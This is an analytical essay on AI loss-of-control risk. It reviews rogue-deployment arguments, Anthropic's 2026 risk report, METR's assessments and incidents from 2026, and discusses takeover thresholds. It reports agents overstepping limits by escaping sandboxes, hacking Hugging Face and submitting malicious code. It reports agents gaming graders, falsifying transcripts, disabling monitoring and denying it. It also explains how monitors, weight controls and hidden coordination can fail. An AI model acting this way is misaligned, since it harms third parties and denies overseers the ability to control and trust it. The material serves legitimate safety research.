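A serious incident could also raise more flags than people can handle. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if one raised 5,000 flags, reviewers who get through 50 transcripts a week would need about two years to clear them at that rate. A company would certainly assign more reviewers in an emergency, but nobody outside knows how much faster the review would go. Some monitors avoid this delay by blocking a dangerous action before it happens. However, they generally block only that one action, and the agent can keep looking for another way to do the same thing.

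A rogue deployment also becomes easier to notice as it grows. Chips inside an AI company are scarce, and researchers are likely to notice when their jobs slow down or fail to start. A deployment large enough to do years of work in a month would occupy hardware that somebody expected to use. In Shlegeris's most extreme case, an AI that secretly controls most of a data centre would also need to falsify the information that would reveal the loss. His argument is least developed on how an AI would get from an hour on ten GPUs to that position. He did not estimate how often the search would succeed.

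### Internal and external deployments compared

A limit on outgoing data could make stealing the weights very slow. If the weights fill one terabyte and the company allows at most one gigabyte of unexplained data to leave the building each day, copying them out would take a thousand days. Enforcing the limit only requires counting bytes, so nobody has to judge intentions. Shlegeris was optimistic about such simple measures, and this was his main reason for thinking that rogue internal deployments might be the bigger problem.

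A rogue copy that stays inside the company is harder to spot than one that is sent out. The company's own systems load the weights onto chips all day, so a rogue internal deployment looks much like normal activity. To tell them apart, the company needs a reliable record of which copies should be running, who approved them and what they are for. Keeping that record is much harder than measuring how much data leaves the network, because tens of thousands of agents are at work and more are starting all the time.

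Once the company discovers the problem, though, a rogue internal deployment is easier to stop than a model whose weights have been stolen. Stolen weights can be in several countries within days, and the developer has no authority over the computers that hold them. The company can stop a rogue internal deployment by shutting down the whole data centre, a last resort that Shlegeris called reliable but expensive. Executives might delay because of the expense, since they would have to stop all the work in the building while their competitors carried on, and they might have only one ambiguous alarm as evidence.

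The advantage lasts only as long as the weights stay inside the company. An AI that expected a shutdown would have good reason to use an internal deployment to prepare an external one, so internal deployments may often be a step towards external ones. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report names self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, and persistent rogue internal deployment as the likely pathways to irreversible harm from internal use. This is compatible with Shlegeris's view that a company can shut an internal deployment down, because cutting the power stops the copies but does not undo what they have already done to a training run or retrieve what they have sent to another computer.

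Whether internal deployments are the greater danger depends on how well companies protect their weights. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and he rejects its argument that the harm would probably be contained if one did. If he is right, Shlegeris loses his main reason for ranking internal deployments as the greater danger, but his argument that a catastrophe would probably begin with a rogue deployment of some kind is unaffected.

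### What a two-part safety case would have to show

Shlegeris proposes a safety case in two parts, one about direct catastrophes and one about rogue deployments. This division follows from the difference between long plans and short ones. The proposal is meant for models so capable that a company can no longer argue they couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried.

The company needs different evidence for direct catastrophes and rogue deployments. A direct catastrophe would take many harmful actions, so a mediocre monitor may be enough, provided that it covers all the work and that missing one action does not make it likely to miss the rest of the plan. The company can test the monitor by planting bad behaviour and counting how much gets through. A rogue deployment may take only a few specific steps, which leaves few chances to catch it. The company therefore has to show either that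 its agents cannot reach the necessary weights, chips and privileged services, or that it would very probably notice one of those steps in time to intervene.

The scheme doesn't easily accommodate a model that corrupts its successor. This can happen while every safety measure is in place, so it belongs with the direct routes, but it might take so few actions that evidence about long plans doesn't protect against it. A company following Shlegeris's outline would need a separate safety argument for this case. It would have to check the training data and the tests themselves, and give the successor no extra trust for passing tests that an earlier model could have altered.

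### How far Anthropic's risk report follows the proposal

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most recent attempt by a developer to make an argument on this scale. It covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic uses internally and has not released. Anthropic assesses eight pathways from misalignment to serious harm, including persistent rogue internal deployment, self-exfiltration, poisoned training data and backdoors in code.

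This list has changed little since Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), but the argument around it has changed. The pilot report relied heavily on Claude Opus 4's limitations, and one of its main claims was that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of work without help. METR agreed with that claim and accepted that each of the nine pathways then on the list added little risk. This was a version of the argument from many actions, since a model that cannot complete enough actions successfully will fail even if nobody is watching. In the August report, Anthropic still argues that current models are not capable enough to get everything right, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* regards this as closer to a rule of thumb than an argument. Anthropic's case now depends much more on whether the company would notice a model attempting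 one of the pathways.

In its August report, Anthropic first divides misalignment by type, according to whether the company already knows about it and whether it appears in many situations or only in particular ones. For each type, Anthropic then considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would be expected to cause and how much of that harm would get past the safeguards. Something close to Shlegeris's two-part division appears only later, where Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use.

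For reversible threats, Anthropic reasons that a model set on causing harm would probably try more than once, often where monitors could see it, and that the monitors would probably catch at least one attempt, after which people would stop the problem. Shlegeris's argument also relies on large numbers, but of actions within a single plan rather than repeated attempts. The same objection about shared blind spots applies to both. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic already detects and tolerates a good deal of minor misbehaviour, so the one attempt that mattered would have to look different from the rest. Even if a monitor flags an action correctly, the person who reads the flag may mistake it for the usual corner-cutting and do nothing.

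For irreversible threats, Anthropic focuses on self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment, and argues that its safeguards would probably stop either before it caused a catastrophe. This is the nearest equivalent to the second half of Shlegeris's safety case. Mowshowitz accepts that the company would probably detect a rogue deployment as it defines one, because the definition is so demanding, but he says the catch is obvious. He presumably means that a smaller deployment would not meet the definition, and Shlegeris expected the trouble to start with those smaller deployments. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic narrowing the question to these two pathways. A company that lists dangers and prepares for each one learns little about how it would cope with a danger it did not list.

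The argument about irreversible threats concentrates on those two pathways, so the corruption of successors seems to count mainly as a reversible threat. That is reasonable if the company discovers the sabotage while it can still discard the affected model and return to an earlier one. It becomes less reasonable with every generation that the corrupted model helps to train and test. The hope that a model would try several times also gives little comfort if one successful attempt is enough.

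SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" in February to "low" and had attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Outside checking has been limited. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR call their work relatively lightweight and base it solely on the company's internal version of the report. For the 2025 pilot, METR also had internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff.

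The largest difference from Shlegeris's proposal is what Anthropic assumes about the model. Shlegeris wanted a case that would hold even if the AI were scheming. Most of Anthropic's confidence comes from its judgement that it would have noticed severe, widespread misalignment, which depends on its claim that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. If that judgement is wrong, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz disputes even this, arguing that safeguards are unlikely to stop misalignment that has already escaped detection.

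## What was found inside AI companies in 2026

Shlegeris had to guess how much access agents would need for their work, and Anthropic's risk report relies largely on the company's judgement of its own models. Evidence that did not depend on that judgement began to appear in 2026. Early in the year, METR studied the agents in use at four companies. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

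### METR's assessment of four companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to the models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used them. METR published its findings in May and summarised them in the progress report where it defines a rogue deployment.

To judge what the agents could do, METR combined the companies' accounts with results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents did best where progress is easy to check. On the MirrorCode benchmark, where an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, they completed tasks that would take a person weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic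 judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Those weaknesses matter a good deal for rogue deployments, because starting one is mostly a programming job, but keeping it hidden from people who are looking for it takes the skills the agents lacked most.

METR looked for evidence of motive in incidents from the companies' public reports, private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended, and for deceptiveness, meaning how much the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence. METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term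 power.

METR therefore had in mind a fairly modest motive, in which the agent would want nothing more once the task was done. Anthropic thought a similar motive plausible for Mythos Preview.

METR was cautiously positive about safeguards. It concluded from information about the models' architecture that none of the four companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads this text should have a good chance of detecting a complicated plan. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. A model trained to write reassuring text might write it whatever it was doing. The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher who tested the monitoring from inside Anthropic defeated it with modest effort, but METR thought this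 would be very hard for current models because monitors would also have access to their planning.

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. He was referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning, when researchers studied it the year before, was not entirely in English and not fully understandable. His testimony is compatible with METR's finding, because a model may need written reasoning even when people can only partly read it. However, partly readable reasoning gives a monitor less information.

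METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring half of this conclusion covers only what would happen once a company had begun to investigate. It does not address how long a company might take to begin, which turned out to be the weak point in July.

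METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess regularly whether the leading AI companies, taken together, pose a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems. By early December 2026, no second assessment of all four companies had appeared. METR's newer work of this kind concentrates on Anthropic. It includes the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which METR published without redactions although Anthropic could have vetoed it, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. In the latter, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Neither review updates the findings about Google, Meta and OpenAI, so those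 findings still describe the models of early 2026.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents had no legitimate reason to access Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software and a known flaw in it. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, to prove that it got in. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no open internet connection. An internal service supplied any software packages the agents needed.

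The agents found that they could leave messages for one another on this service, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate for six days at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and believed that several thousand more items remained unidentified. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

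Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the Senate subcommittee the same figures. He also said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to Liu, whereas the investigators wrote of at least tens of thousands. By the investigators' figure, only a small minority of the agents used the board, about one in 17 if OpenAI launched 20,000.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

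According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and keys for other systems, including the staff messaging platform. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator access on several clusters (groups of machines managed together). This resembles the search that Shlegeris imagined for a small rogue deployment, except that hundreds of agents carried it out together and each could build on what the others had found.

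The agents also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster that supported the sandboxes. That day, agents based on a second unreleased model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

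Many tasks in ExploitGym have no legitimate solution, although nobody intended this. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the company's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

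Agents with impossible tasks rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they had a cheat within four hours that gave them the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days working on ways to fool this check, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked.

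OpenAI's version of the test had no second check. The agents could have received full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

Their cooperation went further than the test required. One agent with a large remaining budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and recruiters persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments that might ruin their chances of passing but would give the others useful information. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway. One hesitated because the target was a real company, then proceeded when another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. Others refused on ethical grounds. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack.

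Painter told the senators that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. Wijk and colleagues reported that at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests. Wherever the investigators saw an agent give its reasons, it wanted to fool the automated grader, not people. This looks less like scheming than Painter's summary suggests, but it is still a serious problem because people depend on the same transcripts to reconstruct what agents did.

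Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on AI for most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to catch, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive, so its account of the agents' motives may be too generous.

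OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7–13 July. The investigators did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the main research model, because OpenAI had locked it away. But they estimated that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

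### How long it went unnoticed

OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents set up the July message board and eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the agents had already started improvising ways to communicate during training runs in May, and people at OpenAI had seen signs of it several times.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
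|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The signs did not trigger a wider response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
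| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials led to an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The first note on a message board dates from 12 May, nearly ten weeks before the alert that led to the investigation. Somebody at OpenAI had seen at least part of the problem almost eight weeks before that alert. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered, even though responders had identified a board the week before.

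METR's conclusion that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation still holds, but only if the investigation looks at the agents' wider activity. When OpenAI investigated on 5 July, it found the damage to the package service and closed the route the agents had used, but it treated the episode as a security flaw and missed the organised group behind it. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but other agents created a new one within a day of the first new test runs. The investigation of 19 July traced more of the agents' activity, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

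OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. By early on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped running, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspected that an outside process had ended the runs but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may somewhat overstate how well the earlier monitors would have done, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The estimate still supports the second premise of Shlegeris's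 argument, that a long series of suspicious actions gives a company many chances to notice, though OpenAI missed those chances because it was not running the monitors on these tests.

### OpenAI's response

On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It publicly disclosed its involvement the next day. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model and closely related models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been in light use.

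The full shutdown took ten days from the alert, although the published accounts describe no agents resisting it at that stage. METR had judged that agents could not keep a rogue deployment running against a high-priority effort to stop it. Even without resistance, such an effort depends on a full list of what is running, and OpenAI's first list was incomplete.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive scores, for the newest models it intended to release. In late August the largest planned run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or tests the model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the training or testing unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.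 OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and then either asking for clarification or stopping.

In September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, asking the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. Liu reported that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* adds that a group of state attorneys general had instructed the company to preserve its records.

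### Whether it was a rogue deployment

OpenAI started every one of these agents. OpenAI says they set up accounts, containers and ordinary programs on other machines, but no further copies of a model. The agents were acting on Hugging Face's servers, but the model itself was still running at OpenAI, so this was not a rogue external deployment.

This was a rogue internal deployment by Shlegeris's definition, or very nearly one. The definition depends on how many safety measures still apply, so one failed measure would not be enough. But OpenAI had switched off its filters for the test and was not running its reasoning monitors, so the sandbox was by far the most important measure left. Once the agents got past it, the system was fundamentally different from the one OpenAI had designed. Agents that were meant to be isolated were working as a group on the open internet, and they later controlled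 some of the machines meant to contain them. The main argument against calling this a rogue deployment is that OpenAI chose not to run the monitors, and that the agents were still in test runs that OpenAI could end.

By contrast, the more natural reading of METR's definition is that this was not a rogue deployment. People had launched the agents and given them budgets, so each had permission to run. The agents did not have permission to organise themselves or attack anyone, but the definition excludes authorised agents that misbehave. The incident could count if the group on the message board were treated as a separate "set of agents" that nobody had approved, though that would stretch the definition.

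The incident was not a rogue internal deployment under Anthropic's definition either. The agents ran without OpenAI's usual monitoring for several days, but that definition requires the model to launch the unmonitored instance itself.

A company that counted only rogue deployments as METR or Anthropic defines them would have recorded none in July, even though the agents had made substantial progress towards being able to start one. Administrator access to a cluster that supports sandboxes does not by itself provide the weights and specialised chips that a hidden copy would need, but it would give an agent an excellent starting point for finding them.

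### Other incidents in 2026

Pistillo and colleagues classify the year's incidents as "bounded" loss of control, meaning events that could cause great damage but people can still contain, perhaps with great effort and expense. All the incidents began in internal deployment, and together they involved all the leading AI companies.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The public learned of many cases months after they happened, as did some of the victims. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

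In one internal case, an OpenAI model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could submit them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model was evidently capable of sustained effort to get past a security barrier, even though its apparent motive was almost trivial.

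Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October bear more directly on rogue deployments. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI called both cases recent, so it presumably took less time to find them than the cases from the spring. The October cases are the hardest of the year's cases to explain as eagerness, because the false denial did nothing obvious to help with the work. They also show how an authorised agent could move towards a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense by removing safety measures from work it was allowed to do.

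Anthropic's delays were at least as long. One of its four cases of unauthorised access during hacking tests dated from January and went unnoticed until August. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

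The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The agents had not escaped containment. Scientific American reported that AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters, and that some of its instructions to them were faulty. AISI had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test in real time, so it was poorly placed to intervene.

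The agents seem to have been trying to complete the test. In some runs they went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so an impossible task doesn't fully explain their behavior. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, so a belief that the target was imaginary doesn't fully explain it either. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

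### Overreach and the pursuit of power

Most of these incidents fit the pattern METR had found in the spring. Agents met an obstacle and went past a limit people had set, to finish a task or get credit for finishing it. This happened across companies and models, in everyday work as well as in tests. The tests had weaker safeguards than normal use, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens in normal use. OpenAI found that restoring the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

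The behaviour closest to a pursuit of power also occurred in the July incident. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. An AI that wanted lasting power would collect the same things. But the group's main projects were all ways of getting a passing grade. When the agent that had handed out many of the assignments learned that Hugging Face's systems had no apparent connection to the test, it seemed to lose interest in them. An agent that valued the access for its own sake would have had reason to keep it. This is weak evidence, because that agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and many of the others had already stopped running.

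Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers were already seeing scheming, by which he meant models knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. The agent that denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring may fit that description. Scheming in the narrower sense requires hiding a misaligned aim to pursue it later, and nothing OpenAI disclosed establishes that the agent did this.

The known incidents would probably look much the same whether or not a few agents were scheming in this narrower sense. Agents that overreach to finish a task tend to leave conspicuous traces, such as crashed services and malicious code in public projects. A competent scheming agent would avoid leaving such traces, so the discovered incidents will include far more overreach than scheming. The absence of known attempts to gain long-term power is mildly reassuring about the models of 2026, because METR found them weak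 at stealth, but it will be less reassuring as models get better at stealth.

A company's exposure depends only partly on the agent's motive. An agent that switches off a monitor to save time leaves the same gap as one that does it to escape control, and other agents can use that gap, as the second OpenAI model did in July with the keys it found. But once the task is done, an agent that only wanted to finish it has little reason to keep an unmonitored copy running, while a scheming agent would have strong reason to keep the copy running and look for more chips.

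## What counts as a chance to take over

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack could count as one attempt, because the agents worked together, or as 700, because each agent could have refused to join. Counting individual commands would give a far larger number, and counting attempts to take over the world would give zero. People who disagree about how many chances a misaligned AI would get are often counting different things.

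Shlegeris counts single actions in his argument about detection. A company that reviews transcripts will tend to count tasks. Anthropic counts attempts by one model in reasoning that a model set on causing harm would probably try more than once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts only the moments when everyone's survival is at stake. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a whole problem allows many tries because mistakes in parts of it are survivable. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but its founders usually get one try at the business. France could lose many clashes with German soldiers in 1940 and fight on, but it could not try again after losing the war.

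Even people who count only the largest moments reach different totals. One reply to Yudkowsky's post considers a plan in which people hand AI safety research over to AIs, and lists three things that could each be called the first critical try: the whole handover, the first point at which the AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, replied that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that the number of such rounds is limited. Another commenter expects roughly one critical try per generation while AIs are building their own successors. The count changes the total risk. For illustration, if each round carried an independent 5% risk, the total would be 5% for one round and about 40% for ten.

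### Rogue deployments and takeovers

An agent has a chance to start a rogue deployment whenever it can reach the weights and some chips and the monitor might miss a few of its actions, which may happen often. A chance to take over requires far more. The agents METR assessed in early 2026 could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment but not kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down, which suggests that none of them had a chance to take over.

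The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). In what he calls a local vulnerability, an AI might get away with some forbidden act if the company's restrictions failed, but this would not put people at serious risk of losing control altogether. For example, an AI might be able to manipulate its training to keep its own values, yet be unable to escape or take over. In a global vulnerability, a similar failure has a real chance of leading to people permanently losing control. Carlsmith reads the talk of a "first critical try" as a claim that the world will at some point enter a global vulnerability.

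A small rogue deployment would normally remain a local problem, but that depends on what the rogue copies could do next. Suppose that agents get 500 chances a year to start a rogue deployment, that one in ten would work, and that one in a thousand of the resulting deployments would grow into a takeover. If the agents acted on every chance, they would start about 50 rogue deployments a year, and the average wait for a takeover would be about 20 years. An observer who counted chances to start a deployment could truthfully report hundreds a year, while one who counted only serious chances to take over could truthfully say there had been none yet. If a more capable model raised the share of deployments that grow into a takeover from one in a thousand to one in ten, the average wait would fall to about ten weeks, even though the company had not changed its permissions or monitoring.

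### Real chances and mistaken ones

An AI can misjudge whether it is able to take over. A commenter on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an online essay about how similar advanced AIs will be to one another, distinguished three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one can currently take over. These abilities may not develop together. An AI that could take over but underestimated itself would miss a real chance, and an overconfident AI might attempt a takeover that could never have worked.

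The agents in the July incident made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. They already had the flags that would have earned them full marks, but they spent days trying to fool a second check that did not exist. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but its actions were reaching real organisations. Neither group was trying to take over, but both cases show how poorly an agent may understand its situation.

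Developers sometimes create false chances by giving a model what looks like an unguarded way to escape, to see whether it takes it. A model that does so reveals something about its motives, but it had no chance in the sense used here, because it could not have succeeded. The number of recorded attempts is a poor measure of the number of real chances, because it will be too high if AIs are often fooled and far too low if they pass up most real chances.

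In his 2024 essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith notes that there may be no definite point at which an AI becomes able to take over, only a series of AIs that are each more likely to succeed. Suppose that five successive models would succeed with probabilities of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The second model has the first chance if any probability above 2% counts, but the fifth does if a chance requires better than even odds. The probability also matters to the AI, because an AI that is almost sure to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure.

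### What makes a try critical

Carlsmith's essay examines what people mean when they say that we must get alignment right on the first critical try. He begins with a very broad sense of the phrase, in which acting on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if a critical failure would follow from its being false. For example, sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison. A drinker who was wrong would not get to learn from the mistake, but the assumption is so likely to be true that nobody worries.

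Carlsmith makes the same point with human extinction at stake. A scientist who runs a small, new kind of experiment near a supervolcano assumes that it will not set off an eruption that kills everyone. No one could learn from that error either, but on the existing evidence it is extremely unlikely. Having only one try is therefore dangerous only if there is also reason to think that failure is fairly likely, and Carlsmith accepts that there might be in the case of AI.

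The broad sense also covers assumptions about what an AI can do. A company that argues its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is making a critical try with respect to that claim, whatever the model's motives. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report relied heavily on this kind of argument. By this count, AI companies have already made many critical tries, so people who say the first one is still to come must mean something narrower.

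Carlsmith also distinguishes getting through a critical try from handling it skilfully. Suppose a developer uses a new model without being sure whether it is scheming. That is a serious risk, but if the training method does not produce scheming, the model would have been safe however careless the developer was. A good outcome would therefore be weak evidence that the developer knew how to prevent scheming.

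For the rest of the essay he uses the narrower meaning, which depends on a decisive strategic advantage. The first critical try comes when an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in taking over if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on the AI choosing not to try. People may not know when this moment arrives, and if they get through it, they may face another by building a more powerful AI that has the same advantage.

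### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, according to how many AIs would have to act and whether they would have to cooperate.

An AI with a unilateral advantage could take over without help from any other AI. An example would be a model so far ahead of its rivals that it could break into almost any computer system and use the captured machines to improve itself. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly avoid creating such an AI and should try to. They would have to keep the rest of the world, including its other AIs, strong enough that no single AI could defeat it. This would be hard if an AI could gain power very quickly by copying and improving itself.

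A group of AIs has a coordinated advantage when its members could take over together and would be able to coordinate if they chose to. Suppose that one company's strongest agent is restrained by an AI monitor, an AI network-security agent and a rival company's model. None of the four could take over alone, but the monitor could approve the agent's harmful actions while the security agent let it out and the rival model declined to help people stop it. Carlsmith considers a coordinated advantage harder to avoid than a unilateral one, because people will probably need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful AIs, and those AIs together may then hold enough power to take over. He thinks some group of AIs is likely to reach this position eventually if AI development continues unabated.

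People could delay it by replacing some of the AI agents that act as guards with tools whose behaviour they can verify or with AI systems that are not agents. They could also keep AIs from communicating unobserved. Carlsmith thinks this may be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat beyond human ability, but he expects it to be difficult against far more capable ones. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July shows that it can be difficult even with the models of 2026.

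AIs have a short-term correlated advantage if people would lose control whenever enough of them sought power within a short period, each for its own reasons and without needing to coordinate. A war or a serious cyberattack might prompt this by making a grab for power more likely to succeed for many AIs at once. One AI's open rebellion could have a similar effect, since others might join in to share the gains or act before people tightened their controls. Carlsmith quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expected an unrecoverable catastrophe to come during such a period of heightened vulnerability. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano also discussed why many systems might fail at the same time rather than just one.

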